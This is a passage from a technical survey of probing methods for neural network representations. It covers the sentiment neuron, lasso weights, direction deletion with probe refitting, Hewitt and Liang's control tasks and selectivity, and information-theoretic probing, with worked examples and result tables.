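The lower two rows concern different claims. A neuron is *sufficient* for decoding a property if a probe using only that neuron does about as well as one using the whole layer. It is *necessary* if every probe without it does clearly worse. The sentiment neuron is nearly sufficient but clearly not necessary. Both can be true because the other neurons can contain the same information.

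How much accuracy the classifier loses when restricted to the sentiment neuron depends on the dataset. On IMDB, its error rises from 7.72% to 8.54%, about a tenth more mistakes. On SST, it rises from 8.24% to 11.48%, or 39% more mistakes. Radford and colleagues reported the comparison on IMDB, where the neuron does best.

Their claim is therefore right in the sense that a single number gives most of the accuracy available from the layer. But it is wrong if it means that the rest of the layer has little information about sentiment, which a reader of the 2017 paper could easily conclude.

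### One hundred random neurons

Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron on SST, where its 88.52% fell in the lower tail of their scores. Only about 24 of the 1,000 sets would have contained the neuron by chance, so its presence can't explain why most of them did better. They conclude that the neuron does not contain "all or most" of the knowledge that sentiment detection requires.

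The experiment is convincing evidence that the information is widespread, but it does not refute compactness, because a probe can combine many weak predictors into an accurate one. Suppose a neuron's activations follow bell curves of equal width for positive and negative reviews, with different means. A threshold halfway between the means reaches 88.5% accuracy if they are 2.4 standard deviations apart. If 100 neurons have equal gaps and independent noise, the gap for their sum, measured in standard deviations, is √100 = 10 times as large as the gap for each neuron. Each neuron then needs a gap of only 0.24 standard deviations, so 100 neurons that are each right about 55% of the time could together match the sentiment neuron.

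Real neurons share some of their noise, so each would have to be better than that. Even so, one input can be far better than any other and still be outperformed by a set of 100. "Most" also fits badly with the table. If chance is 50%, the neuron alone achieves 38.5 of the 41.8 points by which the full classifier beats chance on SST.

Comparing the sentiment neuron with other single neurons is a fairer test of whether it is special. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a classifier on each neuron separately and found that some rival the sentiment neuron, though many are poor predictors. This result weakens the case for a unique sentiment neuron more than the results from random sets do. Sentiment may still be represented compactly, but the result suggests that more than one unit could have been identified as the sentiment neuron.

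They also removed neurons cumulatively, starting with the highest classifier weight, and the remaining classifier still matched the sentiment neuron when about 100 were left. They don't specify whether they ranked the weights by absolute size. If they did, the last 100 neurons would have the weights closest to zero, which would make the result striking. If they ranked by signed weight, those neurons would have the most negative weights and might be very informative. They also don't name the classifier's penalty, which affects how its weights rank correlated neurons.

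When they trained a new network from scratch, it also developed a strongly predictive neuron, but with the opposite sign, as Nvidia's reproduction had. The sign is arbitrary, since a probe can flip it. Because such a neuron kept appearing, the original is unlikely to have been an accident of one training run.

### Sentiment of what?

The name "sentiment neuron" also does not specify which part of the text the neuron describes. Radford and colleagues plotted its value as the network processed reviews and described it as a running estimate of local sentiment. A probe on the final state may therefore depend heavily on how a text ends.

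Donnelly and Roegiest appended one word to every SST test sentence. Adding "Wonderful" lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on the final state of all neurons from 91.76% to 52.17%, and adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. A classifier trained on each neuron's average over the whole text was less accurate on the original sentences, at 88.03%, but scored about 89% with either word added. On full-length IMDB reviews, one extra word had little effect, but ten lowered the final-state classifier's accuracy to between 50% and 53%.

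The probe also gave large weights to more neurons when the activations were averaged, so the number of neurons that appear to matter depends on how the researcher turns a sequence of states into a single vector. The 92.30% accuracy on IMDB supports a claim about what the neuron represents at the end of a long review. The appended words show that this can differ from the sentiment of the whole review.

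### Deletion inside the running network

Donnelly and Roegiest's classifier received activations from an intact LSTM, so the sentiment neuron was still working while the network read each review. In a recurrent network, every unit can affect every other unit at the next step, so some of the 4,095 remaining activations may have been informative partly because the neuron had passed information to them. The experiment shows that a probe doesn't need the neuron's final value, but it doesn't show whether the network needs the neuron to process sentiment.

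A more direct approach is to set a unit to zero while the network runs and measure how well the network performs. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) did this to every unit of an LSTM, one at a time, to find those that track whether a subject is singular or plural. The network was tested on choosing the right verb form. Zeroing one unit, called the plural unit, had a substantial effect even on a test set of mixed sentences. Zeroing another, the singular unit, had a comparable effect only on sentences constructed to make agreement difficult. If zeroing a unit has no effect, then, the reason may be only that the test was too easy.

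Later work on sentiment has used directions instead of single neurons. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes removing a sentiment direction from the activations of Pythia-2.8b, a transformer language model, at every token and every layer. The gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers shrank by 71%, and its accuracy in classifying SST reviews fell to 62%. The model's answers evidently depend on that direction. This result alone doesn't establish that the model needs the sentiment information the direction carried, and a drop near zero wouldn't have established that the model can do without it.

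Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither inference is valid, because deleting one direction usually leaves the information in the layer. In the simplest case, a layer has two neurons that both equal the label y, so h = (y, y). Suppose the probe puts all its weight on the first neuron, as a lasso probe may when neurons are duplicates. Zeroing that neuron gives (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second neuron.

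If the network's later layers use the first copy of y, deleting that copy makes performance collapse even though y is still available in the second. If they use the second copy, performance doesn't change, even though the network depends entirely on y. A large drop therefore shows that the trained network depends on the deleted direction, but not whether it could do the task without y, because the second copy remains.

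### The refitting procedure

Jiang's check costs one extra probe:

1. Train a logistic probe for the variable on one layer's activations. Scale its weight vector to length 1 and call the result ŵ.
2. Run the network again, replacing each activation vector h in that layer with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, which removes the component along ŵ. Record how much worse the network does at its task.
3. Train a new probe, with the same settings, on the altered activations.
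4. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the variable is still there, and the drop in step 2 measures only how fragile the network is to losing that direction.

Jiang tried this on 60 small networks, each trained to track something in a sequence. In the parity task, the network reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the S3 task, it combines a series of rearrangements of three objects and reports which of the six possible orders results. In the Dyck task, it reads brackets and reports how deeply nested the current position is. The networks had four layers of width 128 and used five architectures: a transformer, the recurrent networks LSTM and GRU, and two versions of Mamba, which also updates a running state. Each combination of task and architecture had four training runs.

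After one direction was deleted, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 networks. The two exceptions were both Mamba networks trained on parity, and only one of them showed a large drop. The variable survived the deletion on all three tasks, but the effect on the networks' own accuracy varied. On parity and S3, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance, which would normally count as evidence that they don't use the variable. On Dyck, they lost close to a third.

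To remove more of it, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, the method behind Elazar and colleagues' experiments. The experimenter deletes one probe's direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance or 100 directions have been collected. The experimenter then deletes all the collected directions at once in the running network and compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. This control is essential because removing 100 of 128 dimensions may harm a network whatever they contain.

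On Dyck, 100 random directions alone reduced above-chance accuracy by 31% to 64%, so the table shows the results for 32 directions there. For parity and S3, it shows the results for all the directions that the procedure collected. Each entry is the average percentage of above-chance accuracy that the network lost, with the loss from random directions in brackets.

| Architecture | Parity | S3 | Dyck, 32 directions |
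|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5 (0.1) | 96.8 (3.9) | 82.9 (3.8) |
| Mamba | 46.4 (0.0) | 97.4 (1.0) | 56.4 (3.2) |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2 (0.0) | 98.1 (2.1) | 67.2 (1.0) |
| LSTM | 96.5 (0.0) | 92.5 (0.0) | 57.1 (28.1) |
| GRU | 77.9 (2.4) | 85.3 (2.8) | 72.6 (14.0) |

Deleting a single direction had made the parity and S3 representations look almost irrelevant, but deleting the larger subspace destroyed most of the networks' performance. The LSTM and GRU results on Dyck are weaker, because deleting random directions also did considerable damage there.

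Most of these subspace deletions, which Jiang calls a necessity test, were incomplete by the paper's own standard. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before a new probe fell to chance. For the LSTM on parity, a new probe still scored 86% on average, against 50% for guessing, while the network had lost nearly all its ability to do the task. As in the two-neuron example, the information survived but the network could no longer use it.

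The result for Mamba-2 on parity is much cleaner. After an average of 66 deletions, a new probe scored 51.7% and the network had lost 97.2% of its above-chance accuracy. But in one Mamba network on the same task, deleting 23 directions brought the probe down to 51.4% and the network performed as well as before. Presumably the variable survived in a form that a linear probe can't read, a possibility that Jiang acknowledges for the method in general. Individual runs also varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 40 points for Mamba on parity.

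Standardisation can also undermine tests that delete a single direction. Jiang trains the probes on standardised activations, and converting the weights back to the original scale inflates the weights of neurons whose activations barely vary. In a larger pretrained Mamba network fine-tuned on parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%, but this result is uninformative because the deletion hardly changed the activations.

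Donnelly and Roegiest had in effect already run the refit for the sentiment neuron. Deleting a neuron removes one direction, the one along its axis, and a new probe on the remaining neurons reached 91.87% on SST. Zeroing the neuron in the final state would therefore not remove sentiment from the layer. Zeroing it at every step while the LSTM reads might remove more of it, because the other units would no longer receive the neuron's signal. Retraining a probe on the resulting states would test this, but neither the 2017 nor the 2019 paper did so.

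### What a zero weight means

The lasso's optimality condition states exactly what a zero weight implies. The derivative of the squared-error term with respect to a neuron's weight is minus the covariance between the neuron's activation and the probe's remaining error, y − w·h. Moving the weight away from zero is worthwhile only if this covariance exceeds the penalty. A neuron's weight is therefore zero only if

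|covariance of its activation with y − w·h| ≤ λ

The condition depends on the neuron's covariance with the error left by the selected neurons. Suppose two neurons have correlations of 0.85 and 0.75 with the label and 0.9 with each other, all variables have variance 1, and λ = 0.1. If the probe uses only the first neuron, that neuron's weight is 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. The second neuron's covariance with the remaining error is then 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.075, which is below 0.1, so its weight is zero. If the second neuron were the only input, it would have a weight of 0.65 and predict the label well.

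If the correlation between the two neurons were 0.64 instead, the covariance would be 0.75 − 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.27, and the second neuron would enter the probe. Its correlation with the label would be unchanged, but it would add more to the neuron already there. The same condition holds for a logistic probe, with the predicted probability in place of w·h.

In a layer with redundant information, a zero weight means that the neuron adds too little to the selected ones to justify the penalty. The neuron may still predict almost as well as the one the probe selected, and the network may still rely on it. When an L1 probe uses few neurons, those neurons are enough for the accuracy it reaches, which is a real discovery when the probe uses only one of 4,096. To find out whether other sets would also be enough, researchers have to remove the selected neurons and retrain the probe on the rest.

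## Control tasks: testing whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe can pass a held-out test by memorising a label for each word, so Hewitt and Liang measure this memorising directly. They add a control task that has the same inputs and label set as the real task but that a probe can solve only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

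### Building a control task

For part of speech, the procedure is as follows:

1. List every word type (distinct word) in the corpus.
2. Draw a part-of-speech label for each type at random, with each label as likely as it is in the real data.
3. Give that label to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe on these labels, with the same activations and settings as the real probe, and measure its held-out accuracy.
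5. Subtract the result from the real probe's held-out accuracy.

Take the sentence "we let the cook cook the rice":

| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| we | pronoun | noun |
| let | verb | adverb |
| the | determiner | verb |
| cook | noun | adjective |
| cook | verb | adjective |
| the | determiner | verb |
| rice | noun | preposition |

The real label of "cook" depends on the sentence, but its control label is always "adjective". The activations cannot contain the control labels, because these were drawn at random after the network was trained. To predict them, a probe has to identify the word from its activation vector and look up a label stored in its own weights.

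If a test sentence contains "the rice", the memorised labels "verb" and "preposition" are correct there too. The highest accuracy a probe can be expected to reach is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest.

A high control score shows that the probe could get much of its accuracy by memorising words, but not that the probe trained on the real labels did so, since that probe may have found an easier solution.

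### Six probes with almost the same accuracy

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers. Most of their experiments use the first layer. The text came from the Penn Treebank, which has 45 part-of-speech labels and nearly 40,000 training sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
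| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Dropout sets a random share (here 40%) of the probe's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step. A rank-10 linear probe first reduces the activation vector to ten numbers, each a weighted sum of the activations, and then computes all 45 label scores from those ten.

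The default linear probe memorised enough words to get 71.2% of the control labels right, although people often choose linear probes because they are supposedly too simple to learn a task. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 coordinates and the corpus has tens of thousands of word types, so the probe could not store an arbitrary label for every type. Presumably it stored labels for the most frequent types, which make up most of any text.

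Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so nearly all the additional capacity was of no use for part of speech. The resulting 97.3% on the real task need not mean that ELMo encodes a little more about grammar than a linear probe can extract, because a slightly better lookup table would produce the same gain.

The rank-10 linear probe and the network with ten hidden units each have 10 × 1,024 + 45 × 10 = 10,690 weights. They differ only in their biases and in that a hidden unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Zeroing negative inputs raised control accuracy from 64.0% to 80.6%, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise.

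Hewitt and Liang also trained ten default linear probes and ten default probes with one hidden layer, and compared their mistakes. The hidden-layer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns inside phrases. But they often labelled a singular name ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural name, a mistake the linear probes made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the hidden-layer probes combine a sign that the word is plural with a sign that it is a name, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the mistake comes from the probe and would be misleading as evidence about ELMo.

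### Why closing the gap between training and test accuracy is not enough

A small model shows why a penalty that makes training and test accuracy agree need not make a probe selective.

Suppose that each word type has its own neuron, which is 1 when the word occurs and 0 otherwise. A least-squares probe without a bias has one weight for each combination of word and label. If a word makes up a share f of the training text, the part of the loss that depends on the weight for its control label is

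½ × f × (1 − w)² + (λ/2) × w²

The penalised loss is lowest at w = f / (f + λ). With f = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, w is about 0.09, so the L2 penalty has removed 91% of the weight. The probe still predicts the right label, because the word's weights for the other labels are zero. This holds in both training and test sentences, so there is no gap between training and test accuracy for the penalty to reduce.

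If each label also has an unpenalised bias, a strong penalty does make the probe forget words. Common labels have larger biases, and the probe predicts a word's own label only if

f > λ × (largest bias among the other labels − bias of the word's own label)

With biases of 0.13 and 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.0012, so the probe mislabels words that make up less than 0.12% of the text. A neuron active for every noun would have an f equal to nouns' share of the text, so its weight would remain useful under a much stronger penalty. This is probably why the right amount of L2 regularisation can raise selectivity, provided the layer has directions that many words of the same class share.

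Tuning λ for held-out accuracy gives a researcher no reason to go that far, because memorised labels help on held-out sentences. Hewitt and Liang's main table has nine part-of-speech probes, including three with two hidden layers. All nine score between 97.0% and 97.5% on the real task, but their selectivities range from 3.4 to 33.0. The most accurate probe, the one-hidden-layer network with dropout, has the second-lowest selectivity, while the least accurate, the rank-10 linear probe, has the highest.

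Researchers therefore have to measure selectivity alongside accuracy. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which introduces a software package for probing, recommends training probes of increasing complexity and looking for the point where selectivity starts to drop. Past that point, the probe is flexible enough to fit the random labels, so further gains in accuracy are suspect.

### Weight decay, dropout and early stopping

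Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison on a harder task, predicting dependency edges. The probe has to pick which other word in the sentence each word grammatically depends on. In "we ate the rice", "rice" depends on "ate". The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

The simplest probe for this task is bilinear. It multiplies every activation in one word's vector by every activation in the other's and gives each product a weight. The table compares this probe with a one-hidden-layer network under different kinds of regularisation. Weight decay is the L2 penalty. Hewitt and Liang considered both selectivity and accuracy when choosing the two strengths shown.

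| Probe | Regularisation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | None | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | Dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | Weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | None | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| One hidden layer | Weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Weight decay affected the two probes differently. It lowered the hidden-layer network's control accuracy by 8.7 points and its real accuracy by 1.8, as one would want from a limit on memorising. The bilinear probe's control accuracy rose slightly. Its selectivity rose only because its real accuracy rose more, so a gain in selectivity does not by itself show that a probe memorises less.

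Dropout was the most popular regulariser for probes at the time, and Hewitt and Liang's main result is that it does not reliably make multi-layer probes selective. On part-of-speech tagging, it slightly lowered the selectivity of both multi-layer probes but raised the linear probe's by 3.8 points and the bilinear probe's by 10.1. The bilinear probe's gain is hard to see in the paper, because its selectivity without regularisation is 16.7 in the text but 6.6 in the table. Hewitt and Liang also write that the hand-picked settings beat dropout in every case, but the bilinear probe's results contradict this.

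Early stopping limits the number of training steps. Hewitt and Liang tried limits from 50,000 steps down to 1,500, against a default of 100,000. This barely changed selectivity on part of speech but improved it for hidden-layer probes on dependency edges. They also cut the training set to about 10% and 1% of its size, expecting that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a vocabulary. This improved selectivity on part of speech, but on dependency edges it greatly reduced accuracy on the real task.

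No method worked over a broad range of settings, so a value that worked in this study may not suit another dataset. The study did not test an L1 penalty. One might help, because a yes-or-no probe with k non-zero weights can fit arbitrary labels for only k + 1 words in general position. But if the layer spreads part of speech over many neurons, accuracy on the real task might fall as fast as accuracy on the control task, and the results for weight decay are a poor guide to which would fall more.

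### Which ELMo layer represents part of speech better?

Several earlier studies found that probes on ELMo's first layer predict part of speech slightly better than probes on its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers by selectivity, and added a baseline that keeps ELMo's vectors for individual words but replaces the layers above them with an untrained LSTM. The table gives results for the default linear probe.

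| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer gives 0.6 points higher accuracy, but the second gives 5.4 points higher selectivity. The one-hidden-layer probe shows the same reversal. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to recognise the word and use it as a clue. The second layer's probes do almost as well with less access to that clue, so they must rely more on something the network has computed.

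The second layer's accuracy is also barely higher than the untrained baseline's, at 96.6% against 96.3%. But its control accuracy is 10.5 points lower, so its score is much less likely to come from a lookup table.

The reversal is less general than the paper claims. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe's selectivity is 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, so the first layer scores higher on both measures. The 0.5-point difference in selectivity is probably noise, because the default bilinear probe on the first layer scores 89.0% in one of the paper's tables and 89.7% in another.

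The probe on the baseline is fairly selective, at 20.6, even though the baseline's LSTM has learned nothing about how words combine. ELMo's word vectors presumably place words of the same class near one another, so a probe can learn one rule for many nouns, but it has to memorise each noun's control label separately. A probe can therefore be highly selective even when the activations encode only a word's usual part of speech, not its role in the sentence.

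### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

The second layer is more selective only because its control accuracy is lower, even though the probe is the same. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) objects to control tasks on these grounds.

They probed GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer language model, with a logistic probe, a network with a hidden layer, and prompting. For prompting, they trained 200 vectors to place before the input so that GPT-2 itself would output the label. They repeated every test after resetting GPT-2's weights to random values. The table gives their part-of-speech results.

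| Method | GPT-2's weights | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Hidden-layer probe | Trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Prompting | Trained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Logistic probe | Random | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Hidden-layer probe | Random | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Prompting | Random | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |

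The two standard checks on a probe give conflicting results for prompting. On a random network, prompting scores barely above the 12.58% that comes from always guessing the most common label, so it seems to learn the least by itself. But its selectivity on the trained network is the lowest of the three. Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If that were true, control accuracy would be the same whatever the network's weights, but it falls from 48.75% on the trained network to 35.76% on the random one for the logistic probe, and from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting.

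Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. The networks don't contain the control labels, so the probe has to memorise them, but it can use them only if it can recognise the words. Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM gave higher control accuracy than either trained ELMo layer. That LSTM kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which may have made words easy to recognise.

A control task is still useful for checking one probe on one set of activations. The worry was that the probe reached its accuracy with a lookup table. A low control score is evidence against this, whether the score is low because the probe has too little capacity to store the table or because the activations make the words hard to recognise. The results on a network with random weights fit this reading. The hidden-layer probe scores 47.89% on the real labels and 45.71% on the control labels, and since the network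 has learned nothing, a lookup table is the likely explanation for the probe's accuracy.

Comparisons between probes also remain valid if the probes use the same activations, as in Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results on the first layer. In GPT-2, the logistic probe is 16 points more selective than the hidden-layer probe, but Li and colleagues gave the logistic probe only the last layer and the hidden-layer probe a learned mixture of all the layers, so part of the difference may come from the inputs.

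Comparisons between layers are less conclusive. ELMo's second layer has higher selectivity because it makes words harder to recognise, which does not mean it contains more grammatical information. They are good evidence that the first layer's lead of 0.6 points could come from word recognition, but they don't show which layer represents part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang present their explanation as an alternative hypothesis.

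### Control labels that a probe cannot learn

A control task is informative only if its labels follow a pattern that carries over to the test data. Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines first among their standards for probing research, but they describe a control task simply as giving random labels to inputs. Taken literally, this description can produce a test that every probe passes.

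In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) train probes to predict the letter of the correct answer from the activations of a model that answers questions about images. Their control gives each of 191 questions a random letter from A to D. No question is in both the training and test data, so the expected control accuracy is 25% for a probe of any capacity. The accuracies and selectivities they report imply that control accuracy was below 24% in one case and above 31% in another, which can only be chance variation in a small dataset. Their selectivity is therefore the real accuracy minus a noisy estimate of 25%.

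Jiang used a control with a little more structure for the small networks that track parity, rearrangements and brackets. He kept each sequence of labels intact but assigned it to a different input, so the only pattern left was how often each label occurs at each position. The control probes scored what position alone would give. On parity, that was 50%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. This rules out position as the explanation for the real probes' accuracy, but it doesn't measure how many input-specific labels a probe could memorise.

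Researchers can also make memorising useless by putting different words in the training and test sets. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, does this and argues that control tasks then no longer apply. That seems correct for the worry that a probe memorises word types. Splitting by word works better for spelling than for part of speech, because a handful of words such as "the" and "a" make up most determiners, so the probe would have very few to learn from.

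Selectivity becomes hard to interpret if researchers combine the two methods. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) combines them for probes that predict statistics of short word sequences. It scores the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean. On unseen sequences, the control probes did worse than guessing the mean, so their R² was negative, and subtracting it made the selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

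In the same study, selectivity was negative for two properties of dependency trees because word identity was easier to read from the activations than the real labels. Selectivity still rose steadily as the language model trained. A negative value therefore means only that memorising random labels for words is easier than predicting the property, and the layer may still encode the property.

### Controls for position in chains of thought

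A control task has to match the shortcut a probe could take on the data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapt control tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* to a setting where the likely shortcut is position in the text.

They asked two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to reason step by step on 25 tasks, and stored the activation vector at every token of the reasoning. They then ran the model again with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced its last activation vector in one layer with one of the stored vectors. They labelled the stored vector "recovering" if the model gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of LLaMA's vectors and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

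An L2 logistic probe then predicted this label from a single vector. Mehrafarin and Konstas split the questions into five parts so that no probe was tested on reasoning it had trained on. They chose the penalty from eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000 by cross-validation within the training parts. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random recovering vector higher than a random failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

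Vectors from early in the reasoning are recovering more often than later ones. A probe might therefore score well just by estimating the position of a vector. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe:

- The origin control gives every position in the reasoning one random label, which all questions share. It is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its real success rate, but a probe can no longer tell which questions succeed there.

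Each control probe reuses the penalty strength λ that cross-validation chose for the real probe. This keeps the comparison fair to the probe the paper uses, because a different λ would change its capacity. However, the same λ may not be the best one for learning positions, so the control scores could understate how well this family of probes can use them.

The table gives the mean AUROC over the 25 tasks, for the layers that the paper mainly reports.

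| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position accounts for only part of the probes' success. The within-position control is the more relevant of the two controls because it keeps the relationship between position and success. All 50 probes beat it. The smallest margin was 0.042, for Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the real probe scored only 0.524 and its score varied by more than that margin between parts of the data.

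Position matters a lot on some tasks, which the averages don't show. For LLaMA on multi-step arithmetic, the real probe scored 0.879 and the within-position control scored about 0.70. A reader who saw only the 0.879 would overestimate how much the probe had learned about individual vectors.

Neither control addresses the original concern that a probe might memorise words. Activations at a digit or an equals sign might be recovering more often than activations at "the", and a probe could learn this difference from token identity. A control with one random label per token type would measure how easily the probe can memorise tokens, but the paper doesn't include one.

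Although the probes beat the controls, their weights did not describe well how the two classes differ. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the cosine between each weight vector and the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The median was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, while the median cosine between the pattern and the difference of class means was 0.99. The weights also changed more than the pattern or the difference of means when the training questions changed. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built their steering directions from the means of recovering and failed vectors rather than from the probe weights.

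## Measuring the effort a probe needs: description length and complexity curves

Control tasks rely on a distinction between probes that read a property from the activations and probes that learn it themselves. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this distinction does not exist in information-theoretic terms, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

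### The best probe gives the tightest bound

Let T be a word's part-of-speech label and R its activation vector. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to send the label to someone who cannot see the activations, and H(T | R) is the average number needed if they can. The mutual information is the number of bits saved:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

We can't compute H(T | R) directly because we don't know the true probability of each label given each vector. A probe estimates those probabilities, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂(probability assigned to the correct label) on new data. This equals H(T | R) plus a non-negative term for the probe's errors. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

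In the English data, the labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT's vectors has a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore hold at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A simpler probe with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits would lower this estimate to 3.11 bits, but only because it predicts the labels less well.

On this view, a penalty is useful only if it lowers cross-entropy on new data, so the right λ is the one cross-validation selects. Restricting the probe any further loosens the bound. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks with random depth, width and dropout for each estimate, and kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy.

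An awkward consequence of the argument is that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned, as long as it gives every word in every sentence a different vector. Computing on data cannot add information about a label, a result known as the data-processing inequality, and no information is lost because each vector identifies the sentence it came from. The same would be true of a network with random weights if its vectors were all distinct.

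### Control functions and their gains

Pimentel and colleagues used a baseline that changes the representation instead of the labels. A control function maps each activation vector to a fixed vector for its word, which removes the context. They used pretrained fastText word vectors and also "one-hot" vectors, which start out random and are trained with the probe. The gain is the cross-entropy with the word vectors minus the cross-entropy with BERT's vectors, and it estimates how many bits the context adds.

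They measured gains for a multilingual version of BERT in 11 languages. For part of speech, the gain over fastText was 0.16 bits in English, or 4.4% of the labels' entropy. The gain was largest in Korean, at 8.8%, and negative in six languages, down to −4.2% in Turkish. For dependency labels, such as "subject" or "object", the gain was positive in every language, from 1.2% in Turkish to 12.2% in English. They conclude that BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

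A true gain cannot be negative, since the fastText vector is a function of BERT's, but the estimate can be, because it is the difference between two cross-entropies, each with its own probe error. With perfect probes, the gain would measure how much information a sentence adds about a label beyond the word itself. That amount is a fact about Turkish and would be the same for any network with distinct vectors. Any information about BERT in the measured gains must therefore come from the part that is error under the theory. Pimentel and colleagues largely accept this, and suggest that future work define how easily a probe can extract information.

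They also criticise control tasks. Giving each word one random label removes the ambiguity of real language, and the ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned weights. They ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when knowing a language involves memorising facts about words. It does, but a control task is meant to find out whether those facts came from the network or from the probe's training labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) is more conciliatory, arguing that controlling the labels and controlling the representation are equivalent if the control is randomised.

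### Information that a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had already formally defined ease of extraction in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They give the example of an intercepted message in code, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They therefore define usable information relative to a family of permitted predictors, as the lowest cross-entropy the family can reach without the activations minus the lowest it can reach with them. If the family contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

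Suppose two neurons are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is 1 when they agree. Together they determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither neuron correlates with the label, so the best linear probe has weights of zero and the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two activations, a linear probe can read the label from the product, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about highly nonlinear encodings.

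Some recent work, such as *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025), still describes training a probe as estimating mutual information, although a linear probe's estimate can be zero when the true mutual information is at its maximum.

When measuring usable information, λ instead affects which predictors are permitted, because an L2 penalty has the same effect as some cap on the length of the weight vector. Xu and colleagues prove that, in a linear case with such a cap, the estimation error is at most proportional to 1/√n for n examples. Two researchers who cap the weights differently are measuring the information usable by different families of predictors, so their results may differ.

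### Sending labels in blocks

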